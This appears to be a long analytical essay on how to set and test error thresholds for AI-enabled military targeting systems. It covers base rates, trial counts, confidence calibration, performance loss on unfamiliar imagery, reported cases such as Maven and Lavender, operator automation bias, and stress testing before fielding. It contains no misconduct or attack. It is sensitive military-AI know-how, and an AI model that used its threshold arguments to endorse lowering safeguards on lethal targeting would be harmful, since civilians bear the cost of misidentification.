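A developer can therefore truthfully report 95 per cent precision by testing the drone on a set of images in which half show tanks. A precision requirement means little unless it states the base rate. Recall and the false positive rate are better suited to an acceptance threshold because they don't depend on the base rate. They do depend on the kinds of object in the test, since hay barns, for example, are easier to reject than combine harvesters.

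If the commander wants 98 per cent precision, the system can make only about 0.39 wrong nominations (19 × 2/98) alongside its 19 correct ones. Across 980 non-targets, that is a false positive rate of about 0.04 per cent, or one in 2,500, which is about 125 times lower than the rate that looked respectable at first.

If developers raised the confidence cutoff to reduce false alarms and recall fell to 60 per cent, the drone would find 12 targets, and 98 per cent precision would require a false positive rate of about 0.025 per cent. The limit becomes tighter because there are fewer correct nominations to offset the wrong ones.

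Commanders can also remedy this by sending the drone only where tanks are common. Over a road where scouts have just reported a column, perhaps 200 objects in 1,000 are targets, and the same detector reaches 83 per cent. The expected base rate therefore belongs in the operating envelope, the stated range of conditions in which testers have shown that a system works and users may operate it.

### How many trials a claim needs

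A good result in a small test proves little. If the drone finds 19 of 20 tanks, its measured recall is 95 per cent, but a detector with a true recall of 78 per cent would do at least as well about one time in 20. Testers can guard against such luck by fixing the number of trials in advance.

The simplest plan permits no failures. If a system succeeds in a share R of independent trials, its chance of n successes in a row is R^n. The tester wants a system that is no better than R to pass with a probability of at most 1 − C, where C is the required confidence. Setting R^n equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives

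n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

where ln is the natural logarithm. To show 99 per cent success at 95 per cent confidence, the tester calculates ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1 and rounds up to 299 faultless trials. The 95 per cent is not the probability that the system is good enough. It means that a system with a success rate of 99 per cent or less would survive the test at most 5 per cent of the time.

For the drone's false positive rate of 0.04 per cent, R is 0.9996, and the formula requires about 7,500 non-targets without a false alarm. The recall requirement is much easier to test, since 29 tanks without a miss would show a recall of at least 90 per cent, and 59 would show at least 95 per cent. Filming lorries costs less than assembling tanks, which helps a little, but someone still has to establish the ground truth for all 7,500 non-targets.

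| Claim to show at 95% confidence | Faultless trials needed |
|---|---|
| At least 90% recall | 29 targets |
| At least 95% recall | 59 targets |
| At least 99% success | 299 trials |
| At most 0.1% failure | 2,995 trials |
| At most 0.04% false positives | About 7,500 non-targets |
| At most 0.01% failure | 29,956 trials |

The failure rate in the last row is the upper limit for safety integrity level 4. Few weapons programmes could run that many live trials, so evidence for very low failure rates has to come partly from simulation or recorded data, which may not match conditions in the field.

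A plan that permits no failures can also fail good systems. A system that succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time has only a 74 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. One that succeeds exactly 99 per cent of the time, the minimum, has about a 5 per cent chance. A developer who aims only for the minimum will therefore nearly always fail the test, which is a practical reason to set a desired value above it. Testers can allow one failure if they raise the number of trials from 299 to 473. They must decide this beforehand, because adding trials until the result looks good makes it more likely that an inadequate system will pass by luck.

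Reliability engineers often use trends as well. The Department of Defense suggests plotting major failures, incorrect decisions or losses of control during development, and fitting a curve to predict when the system will reach a suitable level. It warns that most of the models behind these curves don't account for changes in the environment. Software also doesn't wear out as an engine does, and a learned model's errors are unpredictable in timing and size, so the department expects testers to need new measures of reliability. Such a curve can help a manager decide when to book the test range, but it is weak evidence that a weapon meets its threshold. If engineers retrain the drone's model after a failure, they must, strictly speaking, restart the count of trials.

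### Separate conditions and repeated trials

All these calculations assume one set of conditions. If the brigade wants the drone to work in five kinds of weather, at three times of day and over two kinds of terrain, it has 30 combinations to test. At 299 faultless trials for each combination, that requires 8,970 trials. Showing a false positive rate of 0.04 per cent in each would require nearly 225,000 non-targets in total.

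Even an excellent drone would probably fail such a programme. A drone with a true success rate of 99.9 per cent in every condition has about a one in 8,000 chance of completing all 8,970 trials without a failure. Testers can make the programme less demanding by permitting a few failures or by combining conditions, but to combine conditions they need evidence that the system behaves similarly in them. They also have to choose which conditions to test, which is a large part of designing a stress test.

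Another answer is to approve a system only for limited tasks and extend the approval as it performs well, much as a human operator gains qualifications. The Department of Defense calls this task-based certification. Testers withhold approval for tasks on which there is too little evidence that the system is trustworthy. The drone might begin with daylight searches over dry farmland and need new trials before it flew in snow. This keeps the number of trials manageable, provided that units in the field respect the limits when the weather worsens.

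Making trials independent is harder than running many of them. Suppose testers film ten parked lorries and extract 30 frames of each, which gives 300 frames, slightly more than the formula requires. The model labels them all correctly. If its result on one frame of a lorry fully determines its result on the other 29, the test contains ten trials rather than 300. Ten faultless trials show only that the success rate is at least 74 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

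Most cases lie between these extremes. A standard approximation is to divide the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per vehicle and ρ is the correlation between results within a vehicle. With 30 frames per vehicle and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 frames are equivalent to about 19 independent trials, which support a claim of about 85 per cent. Different lorries filmed on the same afternoon also share light, haze and a camera. A test report should therefore state how many vehicles, days and places it covers, as well as the number of images.

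### What an average can hide

A system can average 95 per cent recall across 30 conditions while reaching 97 per cent in 28 of them and only 67 per cent in the other two. If those two are snow at dawn and snow at dusk, a brigade may have to depend on the system in them for months. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in the desert. A threshold for changed conditions could require a minimum recall in each setting, or limit how far recall may fall between settings.

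Averaging over different kinds of object causes a similar problem. The 7,500 non-targets might include 7,400 barns, cars and trees and only 100 buses. If the system misidentified none of them, the test would support the claim of 0.04 per cent for the whole mixture, but it couldn't rule out a false positive rate of nearly 3 per cent for buses. If harm to civilians is the main worry, testers need to include far more buses than would turn up by chance.

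Learned models are also occasionally wildly wrong, as the Department of Defense notes, and developers can sometimes accept a slightly worse average to avoid such errors. If developers know the acceptable limits, they can train the model for the best average performance within them. How much the worst errors matter depends on when they occur. A commander can tolerate the risk of some because they arise only in very rare situations, but others occur just when the mission depends on the model.

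Designers can also pair the model with a simpler, more dependable one. In this arrangement, called runtime assurance, a monitor checks whether the current input resembles the training data and switches control to the simpler model if it doesn't. The acceptance threshold should apply to the whole combination. Testers have to show that the monitor detects unfamiliar inputs in time, that the switch works, and that the simpler model can do the job. According to the Department of Defense, this can complicate testing considerably because the combination has failure modes that neither model has alone.

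### Calibrating confidence scores

The operator sees a confidence score with each nomination, and a commander may reasonably treat a vehicle marked 95 per cent differently from one marked 60 per cent. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the labels are right. To check this, testers sort the labels into bands by score and compare the average score in each band with the share of labels that proved correct. In a band of 100 labels scored at 90 per cent, chance alone can move that share by six percentage points, so a close check needs several hundred labels in each band.

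A common fix is to divide the network's raw scores by a constant before the softmax converts them into percentages. In the earlier example, dividing by 2 lowers the confidence for "tank" from 84 to 63 per cent. The order of the labels stays the same, so the network makes the same mistakes but with lower confidence. Testers choose the constant using labelled data and should check the result on other data.

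Scores can lose their calibration when the drone moves to a different area. Suppose a test set contains equal numbers of targets and non-targets, and labels with a score of 95 per cent are right 19 times for every time they are wrong. Over the farmland, non-targets outnumber targets by 49 to one. Even if every vehicle looks exactly as it did in the test, the odds that such a label is right fall from 19:1 to 19:49. The operator's screen still shows 95 per cent, but the label is right only 28 per cent of the time.

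An acceptance threshold needs limits on misses and false alarms as well as on calibration error, because a well-calibrated detector can still be useless. Over farmland where 2 per cent of objects are tanks, a program that assigned every object a 2 per cent chance of being a tank would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help anyone tell the tanks from the other objects.

Testers also use "calibrated" to describe an operator's trust. In the Department of Defense's sense, trust is calibrated when the operator relies on the system as far as its performance warrants. Misleading confidence scores make this harder. Even when the scores are accurate, a hurried operator may approve everything above 80 per cent without considering the chance of error, which can be nearly 20 per cent.

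### Why decision-support systems often lack a single error rate

Testing the drone is relatively simple because an object either is an armoured vehicle or is not. A decision-support system is harder to test because it may also translate an intercepted call, link it to a person, estimate how many civilians are nearby, rank the possible targets and propose a weapon, and each output can be wrong in a different way. Some outputs, such as the ranking, have no agreed correct answer, since two competent officers may rank the same ten targets differently.

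Errors also accumulate. If a nomination depends on four independent steps, each correct 95 per cent of the time, all four are correct only 81 per cent of the time. In practice the errors may be linked. Khlaaf and Myers West describe Israeli systems in Gaza in which faulty transcription and translation of intercepted Arabic could feed into target identification. They also describe an algorithm that estimated the number of civilians in an area from mobile phone data, but did not account for phones that were switched off or children without phones. A test of target identification alone would miss errors in the civilian estimate, which could affect the decision to strike just as much.

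The person reviewing the output also affects the result. Of the drone's 68 nominations, a careful operator might reject 44 of the 49 wrong ones and one of the 19 right ones. That leaves 18 correct and 5 wrong, a precision of 78 per cent. An operator under time pressure who rejects only half of the wrong ones ends with a precision of about 42 per cent. The software is identical in both cases, so an error rate for the software alone doesn't predict how many wrong targets reach a pilot.

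The Department of Defense's guidance reflects this difficulty. Its September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems leaves out systems that help people make decisions but do not physically act. Its earlier guidebook on AI-enabled systems discusses teams of people and machines. Measures exist for trust, workload and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily), but the department describes measures of how the team works together as incomplete. It also argues that good test outcomes are not enough, and that testers have to find out whether the team made its decisions for valid reasons.

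A regulator can still set thresholds for such systems, though probably several instead of one. One might limit wrong identifications when software nominates a target, another might limit how far estimates of civilian presence fall below the true number, and a third might apply to the strikes that trained users approve in a realistic exercise. The third is closest to the harm, but its results also depend on the users' training and how much time they had.

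### Who decides how much error is acceptable

Statistics can show whether the drone's false positive rate is below 0.04 per cent, but not whether that threshold is low enough. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that people with an interest in selling or promoting AI have taken over that judgement and weakened the standards.

Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later pioneered the analysis of technological risk, separated measuring a risk from deciding whether to accept it. He thought that in a democracy, technologists should only measure the risk, and representatives of society should decide how much to tolerate. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, which is comparable to the risks of ordinary life. He also observed that societies value harm in different ways. If the burden on each individual matters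 most, one person disabled for a year is worse than 365 people disabled for a day each. Military organisations, in his view, give too much weight to the collective total.

According to Khlaaf and Myers West, AI companies and organisations focused on "AI safety" have used an alleged arms race with China, and speculative dangers from future AI, to justify fast adoption with lower thresholds. They accuse these groups of using established terms in ways that make them meaningless. In safety engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. AI laboratories have applied the term to claims such as a model not causing "large-scale catastrophe", without defining or quantifying it. The Pentagon's Task Force Lima, set up to create a framework for evaluating large general-purpose models in defence,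 assessed broad capabilities rather than adapting existing safety practice. A unit for rapid experimentation later replaced it.

This is good evidence that nobody has settled the acceptable level of harm and that companies have influenced the terms of the discussion. It is weaker evidence that thresholds have fallen, because it consists mostly of missing numbers and changed vocabulary, not examples of weapons whose permitted error rate rose. The criticism also applies more to large general-purpose models than to a small detector with a defined task, which testers can at least check against 7,500 labelled objects. But a missing threshold can have the same practical effect as a low one, because no result would count as a failure.

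The argument against a strict threshold is that delay and human error also kill people. Suppose crews hit the wrong object in 4 of every 100 engagements, and a new system would do so in 2. If an army carries out 1,000 engagements a year and holds the system back for an extra year to try to show an error rate of 0.1 per cent, it hits the wrong object 20 more times than it would have with the system. A slow test can also leave soldiers without a defence that already works better than the one they have. On this view, a standard stricter than the best available alternative harms the people it is meant to protect.

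The argument is sound if its numbers are right, but it depends on reliable error rates for both the crews and the system, which often nobody has measured. It also assumes that the number of engagements stays the same. If faster targeting raises the total from 1,000 to 3,000 a year, wrong strikes increase from 40 to 60 even if the error rate falls from 4 to 2 per cent. Deaths can therefore rise while the error rate improves, which is a reason to limit total harm as well as error per strike. The law of war's proportionality rule also requires a separate judgement about each attack.

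Safety engineers have a principle that can accommodate part of both positions. They reduce the remaining risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which Khlaaf and Myers West cite as an established aim. A public body could set an upper limit on risk that applies however urgent the need, and below that limit testers could weigh further reductions against the drawbacks of waiting. Khlaaf and Myers West want civil society, legislatures and judicial bodies to help set such limits. The Department of Defense recommends that programmes document their risk tolerance and the acceptable range of behaviour before deployment, but a programme can do that without consulting anyone outside the armed forces.

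Secrecy makes wider participation harder, though perhaps less than it seems. Simmons-Edler and colleagues believe that states could agree on standards without disclosing sensitive details, and that each government could test its weapons with its own personnel. Similarly, a legislature could set the maximum rate at which a drone may nominate civilian vehicles as targets, and how confident testers must be that the drone stays within that limit, without publishing the range at which it recognises a tank.

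## Why laboratory scores fail to predict performance in use

A detector that finds 95 per cent of the tanks in a laboratory test may find far fewer on a battlefield, where the terrain, weather and camera are different. Even if it performs equally well there, the number of wrong strikes depends on the operator, who may accept the detector's mistakes or reject its correct answers. Testers can measure both effects, but not by scoring the detector alone on images like those it was trained on.

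### How a model comes to depend on its surroundings

During training, a network learns to use any feature that reduces its errors on the labelled images, whether or not that feature belongs to the object. Suppose 95 per cent of the tanks in a training set stand on churned mud and most of the lorries stand on tarmac. The network can get most of its answers right by recognising mud. Developers usually hold back some images for testing, but images from the same flights show the same mud, so the network still scores highly. In a stony desert, where there is no mud, it loses the feature it relied on most.

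A model can also fail when it relies on features that do belong to the object. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) describes how models trained on ground-level photographs recognise a car partly by its wheels and side profile, which are not visible from a drone directly overhead. Thermal cameras add a further difficulty because a vehicle's appearance depends on its engine heat, its materials and the recent weather. The same lorry may look bright against a cold road at night and dark against a hot one at midday.

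Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a less obvious version of the problem, in which a weapon trained on many kinds of landscape but validated only in temperate Europe may perform badly in tropical or East Asian settings. The cause is repeated tuning, in which developers build several versions of a model, test them, keep the best one and start again. Suppose version A finds 90 per cent of vehicles in German fields and 88 per cent among rice paddies, while version B finds 92 and 75 per cent. A team that tests only in Germany will choose B, giving up 13 points in Asia for two in Europe without seeing the loss. Further rounds can increase that loss. A developer's assurance that the training data covered every climate is therefore weak evidence that the weapon will work in all of them, unless the validation data covered them too.

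### Measured losses on unfamiliar images

Most studies of object detectors report a score called average precision. The detector draws a box around each object, and the box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. Testers lower the confidence cutoff step by step, record the precision at each level of recall, and average the results. A perfect detector scores 100, but a score of 50 doesn't mean a detector finds half the vehicles. Scores that use different overlap requirements are not comparable.

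In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026), Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO measured the effect for vehicles in infrared drone footage. They trained a detector on three collections of images. It scored 63.3 on images held back from those collections. On Kust4K, an unfamiliar collection with a similar viewpoint, it scored 50.8. On VTUAV it scored 25.6. Drones filmed VTUAV from 5 to 20 metres up, whereas nearly all the training images came from 80 metres or higher. Repeated training runs gave almost the same scores, so chance variation in training does not explain the drops.

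The drop from 63.3 to 25.6 overstates the effect of unfamiliarity, because VTUAV may be a harder collection. For a fairer comparison, the team added real infrared images from each new collection to the training data, which raised the scores to 67.5 on Kust4K and 52.3 on VTUAV. Unfamiliarity had therefore lowered the score by about 17 points on Kust4K and by about 27 on VTUAV, roughly half of what the detector could achieve on VTUAV.

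Eker and colleagues tried many kinds of extra training data. The detectors' scores on the familiar images of the three original collections stayed between 62.9 and 63.8, while their scores on VTUAV ranged from 21.1 to 52.3. A buyer who saw only the familiar-image scores could not have told which detectors would do best or worst on VTUAV.

Part of the loss was unrelated to heat, since adding ordinary colour images of the new places, converted to grey, recovered about half of the lost points on Kust4K and 30 per cent on VTUAV. Grey images contain no thermal information, but they show the detector new backgrounds, viewing angles and vehicle sizes. An army may well have ordinary video of a region before it has thermal footage, so this is a practical partial remedy. The best mixtures of grey and artificial infrared images still fell about 5 points short of real infrared on Kust4K and nearly 11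 short on VTUAV.

A change of country can affect a detector's performance even when the camera's viewpoint stays much the same. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025), Fang, Jeon and colleagues trained four detectors on aerial photographs of Selwyn, New Zealand, and tested them on photographs of Utah. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University, the US Army Research Laboratory and Florida State University, used the same resolution and image size throughout and looked only for small vehicles. They counted a detection as correct if it fell within about 1.5 metres of the vehicle's centre. They then generated artificial pictures of Utah, labelled them automatically and used them to retrain the detectors.

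| Test images | Detector | Score when trained elsewhere | Score after adding data for the new place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kust4K | RF-DETR | 50.8 | 67.5 (real images) |
| VTUAV | RF-DETR | 25.6 | 52.3 (real images) |
| Utah | Faster R-CNN | 53.1 | 69.3 (artificial images) |
| Utah | ViTDet | 55.7 | 72.0 (artificial images) |
| Utah | YOLOv8 | 62.9 | 75.4 (artificial images) |
| Utah | YOLOv5 | 63.2 | 68.8 (artificial images) |

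The Utah scores use a more lenient overlap requirement, so only the two scores within a row are comparable. The gains of 6 to 16 points in Utah roughly indicate how much performance was lost in the move from New Zealand, and real labelled images of Utah might have shown a larger loss.

Even the ranking of the detectors changed with the training data. YOLOv5 was marginally better than YOLOv8 in Utah after training on New Zealand, but nearly 14 points worse after training on DOTA, a public collection of aerial images. An army that picks the model that scores best on one dataset may therefore get the wrong one for its own theatre.

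Thermal detectors that look for drones, as an air-defence unit might use, show even larger losses. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) tested detectors on datasets other than the one they were trained on. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the mean score was 0.705 on the easiest dataset and 0.027 on the hardest, LRDDv3, even though a detection counted as correct if its box overlapped the true one by only a quarter. On another dataset, CST, the share of detections that were wrong (the false discovery rate) was 3 per cent for a detector trained on CST and 76 per cent for detectors trained elsewhere.

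The losses also depended on the direction of transfer. Models trained on grey-scale collections did very badly on LRDDv3, but models trained on LRDDv3 did much better on some of the other collections. Similarly, a model that performs well when moved from desert to forest may not do so when moved from forest to desert. In the benchmark, recording and labelling faults also reduced scores even on familiar data, so some of the apparent failures may come from errors in the ground truth.

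General-purpose models also have this problem. Fang and colleagues tested three detectors that look for any object a user names in words, and these scored between 8.7 and 17.9 in Utah. One cause is the ground-level training described above, which had already weakened older models' performance. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance*, a 2025 survey, reports that two standard detectors lost 30 and 50 per cent of their performance on aerial datasets.

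The length of the label list also affects scores. In *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, the model Grounding DINO did 15 times better with about three possible categories per image than with 80. It could pick out the objects but confused overlapping categories such as "vehicle" and "small car". A laboratory test that offers only the categories present in each image gives the model information it won't have on a mission.

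These studies show that large losses are common, but they explain the causes less well. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) argues that the standard aerial collections come disproportionately from certain places and times. If every desert image was taken in summer with one type of camera, nobody can tell whether the sand, the season or the camera caused a failure. The collections also show mostly civilian cars whose drivers had no reason to hide, whereas soldiers camouflage their vehicles. The scores therefore can't predict how many points a particular weapon will lose.

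### Military trials and combat reports

Public results from armed forces contain less detail. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, published by Defense One, reports a 2021 account by Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force of a trial of an experimental target-recognition program. The program performed well on data from one sensor, which viewed a single surface-to-surface missile from the side and above. When the testers switched to another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly above, accuracy fell to "maybe about 25 percent", but the program still reported 90 per cent confidence. Simpson blamed the training data.

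This result comes from a real test, but it is weak evidence. Simpson gave it in a talk, without a sample size, and the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together. Later accounts have also made the test sound more like combat than it was. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) describes the 25 per cent as performance "in real conditions", whereas Simpson described a change of sensor data. The 90 per cent figure is arguably more worrying, because a commander who relied on it would have had no warning that the system was performing poorly.

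The best-known comparison of AI with human analysts comes from exercises in which the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Project Maven. According to Military Times, citing figures Bloomberg published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. An overall score like this depends heavily on how much bad weather the test includes. For example, if a quarter of the trials took place in conditions where Maven scored 30 per cent, it must have scored about 70 per cent in the rest. Military Times gives no score for the analysts in bad conditions, so it is unclear whether the weather widened the gap or affected the analysts similarly.

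Those figures are out of date, because the Pentagon's models have changed since then. CSIS reports that "by all accounts" Maven has improved dramatically, but it gives no newer accuracy scores. Supporters usually cite a productivity figure. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes the achievement as artillery firing efficiency. Handling as many targets with far fewer people saves a great deal of labour, but it doesn't show what share of the targets were correct.

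The Air Force's DASH-2 exercise in 2025 had the same limitation. According to ThreatBeat's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, staff officers produced three plans for striking a set of targets in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, or about 400 times as many plans per second. But not all of the AI plans would have worked, so someone has to check them. If an officer needs five minutes per plan, checking all ten takes 50 minutes, which removes most of the speed advantage.

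Evidence from Ukraine comes mostly from makers and officials. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets", because the rest are camouflaged. He expects it to do better in large offensives, where vehicles are in the open. Matviyuk sells such drones and gives no count of flights or targets, but his estimate is unfavourable to his own product, which makes it more believable than an advertisement. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's claim of 70 per cent for Avengers Labs does not necessarily conflict with his estimate, because the ministry's figure concerns equipment visible in video streams.

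Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite a 2025 Army Recognition report that the Lancet hit its target in 77.7 per cent of more than 2,800 launches. A hit depends on the operator, the airframe, jamming and the target's movements as well as on any recognition software. The hit rate therefore can't show whether the software was switched on or how well it recognises a howitzer.

The deadliest case of 2026 may have resulted from outdated intelligence rather than a recognition error. On the first day of the war in Iran, an American Tomahawk missile hit a primary school in Minab, killing at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. The school building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound but was walled off from it between 2013 and 2016. People briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated intelligence. Former officials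 blamed human error rather than AI. More than 120 members of Congress asked whether Maven had helped to identify the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. As of late March, the Pentagon had not given an explanation. If the preliminary findings are right, a perfect score at recognising buildings would not have prevented the strike, because the error was in an outdated record.

### How operators respond to automated advice

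Operators deferred to machines long before neural networks guided weapons. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* opens with an incident from the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. A Patriot missile system's software misclassified a British Tornado jet as an incoming anti-radiation missile. The American troops operating the system had very little time to question the classification, and they fired at the jet, killing both crew members.

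Psychologists also call automation bias overtrust when they emphasize the person's excessive confidence in the machine. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024), in which Holbrook, Holman and colleagues ran two experiments with more than 500 participants in total. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians and of the destruction left by a drone strike. Each participant then saw a rapid series of images with symbols marking them as friend or enemy. One image reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it was friend or enemy and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with the decision, and the participant could change it.

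The robot's advice was random, yet participants reversed their decision in most cases where it disagreed with them. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing. Whether the robot was physically present or on a screen made no difference. Participants trusted a more humanlike robot only slightly more than the least humanlike one.

This is strong evidence that people can give way to bad advice in a task about killing, but weaker evidence of how often trained drone operators would do so. The participants were not serving operators. They couldn't look at the image with its symbol again and had no way of knowing that the second opinion was a guess, so deferring to it was not foolish. An operator who has time to replay the video or call another unit is more likely to catch a mistake.

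Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents tried to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, received a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. The experiment varied how well tested and competent the adviser appeared to be. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty also affected how much people relied on the advice.

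The study suggests that a short introductory course might make an army's operators more trusting without improving their judgment. However, it compared people who already had different levels of knowledge and did not train anyone, so it can't establish what a course would do. Its respondents were also ordinary adults answering a survey, not soldiers reviewing targets.

Some users reject the AI's help. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes earlier tests in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, put AI assistants in fighter cockpits, and at least one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help. Even a reliable model contributes nothing if its user ignores it. A laboratory score can therefore underestimate performance in use when the operator catches the model's errors, and overestimate it when the operator approves everything or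 rejects good advice.

More recent evidence, on workload, comes from reporting and testimony rather than experiments. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven, told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. She thinks the ability to cross-check them is quietly eroding. If 20 people each spent a 12-hour shift only checking targets, they would have just over 14 minutes per target at 1,000 a day and just under three at 5,000. The actual number of checkers is not public, but unless it grew fivefold, each target gets less attention or some get none.

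*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on a congressional hearing in September at which witnesses doubted that human approval is enough to ensure control. An operator may be able to reject a recommendation but lack the time or information to justify doing so. The witnesses did not measure how often this happens, but their point shows why a high approval rate is hard to interpret. An operator who approves 98 per cent of recommendations may be working with an excellent model or may have stopped checking.

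### The dispute over Lavender

The most serious allegations of rushed approval concern Lavender, an Israeli military system that Simmons-Edler and colleagues list among deployed AI-LAWS. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

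According to the same investigation, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand, and the army approved wide use of the system after finding that about 90 per cent were correctly linked to Hamas. If so, the army had in effect applied an acceptance threshold. A sample of 300 would estimate the accuracy rate reasonably well, to within about three percentage points. But a 10 per cent error rate on a list of 37,000 would mean 3,700 people wrongly linked to Hamas, and even a correct link doesn't by itself make someone a lawful target. At 20 seconds per name, one officer would need about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks, to check the whole list.

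The Israeli military rejected this description and denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law.

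Public evidence cannot settle the dispute between the officers and the Israeli military. The officers gave detailed and partly overlapping accounts, but they were anonymous and may have described only particular units or weeks. The military's reply describes what its rules require, while the allegation is that officers did not follow them. Logs could resolve much of the dispute if they recorded how long analysts spent on each name, which original sources they opened, and how often they rejected a name. Even on the military's own account, the most important number would be the share of approved targets who were not what the analysts believed them to be, rather than the accuracy of the database.

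### Testing the operator and the machine together

To measure how well operators and software perform together before a war, testers need three sets of results on comparable cases with known ground truth: operators working alone, the software working alone, and operators using the software. They can then see whether the combination is better than either alone. The most basic measure is the joint error, the share of final decisions that are wrong.

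Joint error alone doesn't show what the operator contributed. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 vehicles as targets or non-targets and gets 900 right, and two operators review the same 1,000 results:

| | Correct advice overridden (of 900) | Wrong advice overridden (of 100) | Wrong final decisions | Joint error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 20 | 30 | 20 + 70 = 90 | 9% |
| Operator B | 80 | 70 | 80 + 30 = 110 | 11% |

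Operator A has the lower joint error but catches fewer than a third of the model's mistakes. Operator B catches 70 per cent of them but also rejects more good advice. If the model's 100 mistakes were all buses marked as targets, A would approve 70 of them and B only 30. Most commanders would then prefer B, unless B's extra rejections had let dangerous targets escape. Testers should therefore record correct overrides, mistaken overrides and the type of each error separately.

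Human review catches fewer of a model's errors when people and software fail on the same cases. Suppose the model is wrong about 10 per cent of vehicles and operators on their own are wrong about 20 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about only 2 per cent. But if both rely on the same image and fog or camouflage obscures the vehicle, both might be wrong about as many as 10 per cent, and human review would then catch none of the model's errors.

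Observing overrides takes planning, because a good model makes few mistakes. A model with an error rate of 1 per cent would make about three wrong recommendations in 300 cases, too few to show how operators handle them. Testers can insert known errors, and with about 100 of them could measure the override rate to within ten percentage points. The inserted errors should resemble the model's real ones. Operators would easily reject an obvious error, such as a haystack labelled as a tank, and so would look more vigilant than they are. Operators also shouldn't know how many errors to expect.

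The order of events in a test can change the result. Holbrook and colleagues, like Horowitz and Kahn, asked people for their own judgement before showing them the advice, which makes changes of mind easy to count. A Maven analyst sees the yellow box straight away and may never form a separate opinion, so a test that begins with an unaided judgement may make operators more independent than they would be at work. Testers can deal with this by giving some operators the advice from the start and comparing their final errors with those of operators who never see it.

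For every case, testers should record how long the operator took, how many other cases were waiting, and whether the operator looked at the original video or only at the label. They should also repeat the trial at several speeds, because an operator who catches 70 of 100 wrong recommendations with three minutes for each may catch only 25 with 20 seconds for each. The approval should specify the pace at which the team passed, for example no more than 20 nominations an hour for each operator, just as it specifies the terrain and the weather.

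## Stress tests before a system is fielded

An approval that specifies terrain, weather and working pace needs evidence of when the system fails. Testers get that evidence by stating the conditions in which the system should work and making them worse until it fails. They then fix the system or restrict its use. The Department of Defense describes methods for this testing in its September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems. The guidebook is advisory, and the department does not claim that following it guarantees success.

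The hypothetical drone that searches farmland for armoured vehicles can illustrate each step. Suppose it now also flies its search pattern without a pilot.

### Stating the operating envelope

The drone's proposed envelope might be daylight, open farmland, a height of 80 to 120 metres, visibility of at least three kilometres, a working link to the operator, and no more than 20 nominations an hour. It should also specify how common targets must be, since precision depends on that. The crew must be able to check each limit before launch. Soldiers can estimate visibility, but a limit such as "familiar terrain" is of little use because they can't tell whether today's fields resemble the training images.

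Limits on behaviour are harder to write. The Department of Defense finds that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad, too narrow or untestable, and gives the example of a robot arm that has to pick up a tool. A rule that the arm must touch no objects contradicts the requirement to grasp the tool. If engineers instead list the objects it must avoid, the list will omit something that later enters the workspace. The drone's requirements could conflict in the same way if it had to search every road and also keep away from civilians.

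Testers then break the mission into parts they can measure separately. The department uses a cycle from military theory in which a system observes, orients itself, decides and acts. The drone's camera takes a picture, the neural network finds and labels vehicles, the flight software chooses where to look next, and the motors move the drone there. The department recommends testing single components first, then groups of them, then the whole aircraft, because the complete system can interact with the world in too many ways to test them all.

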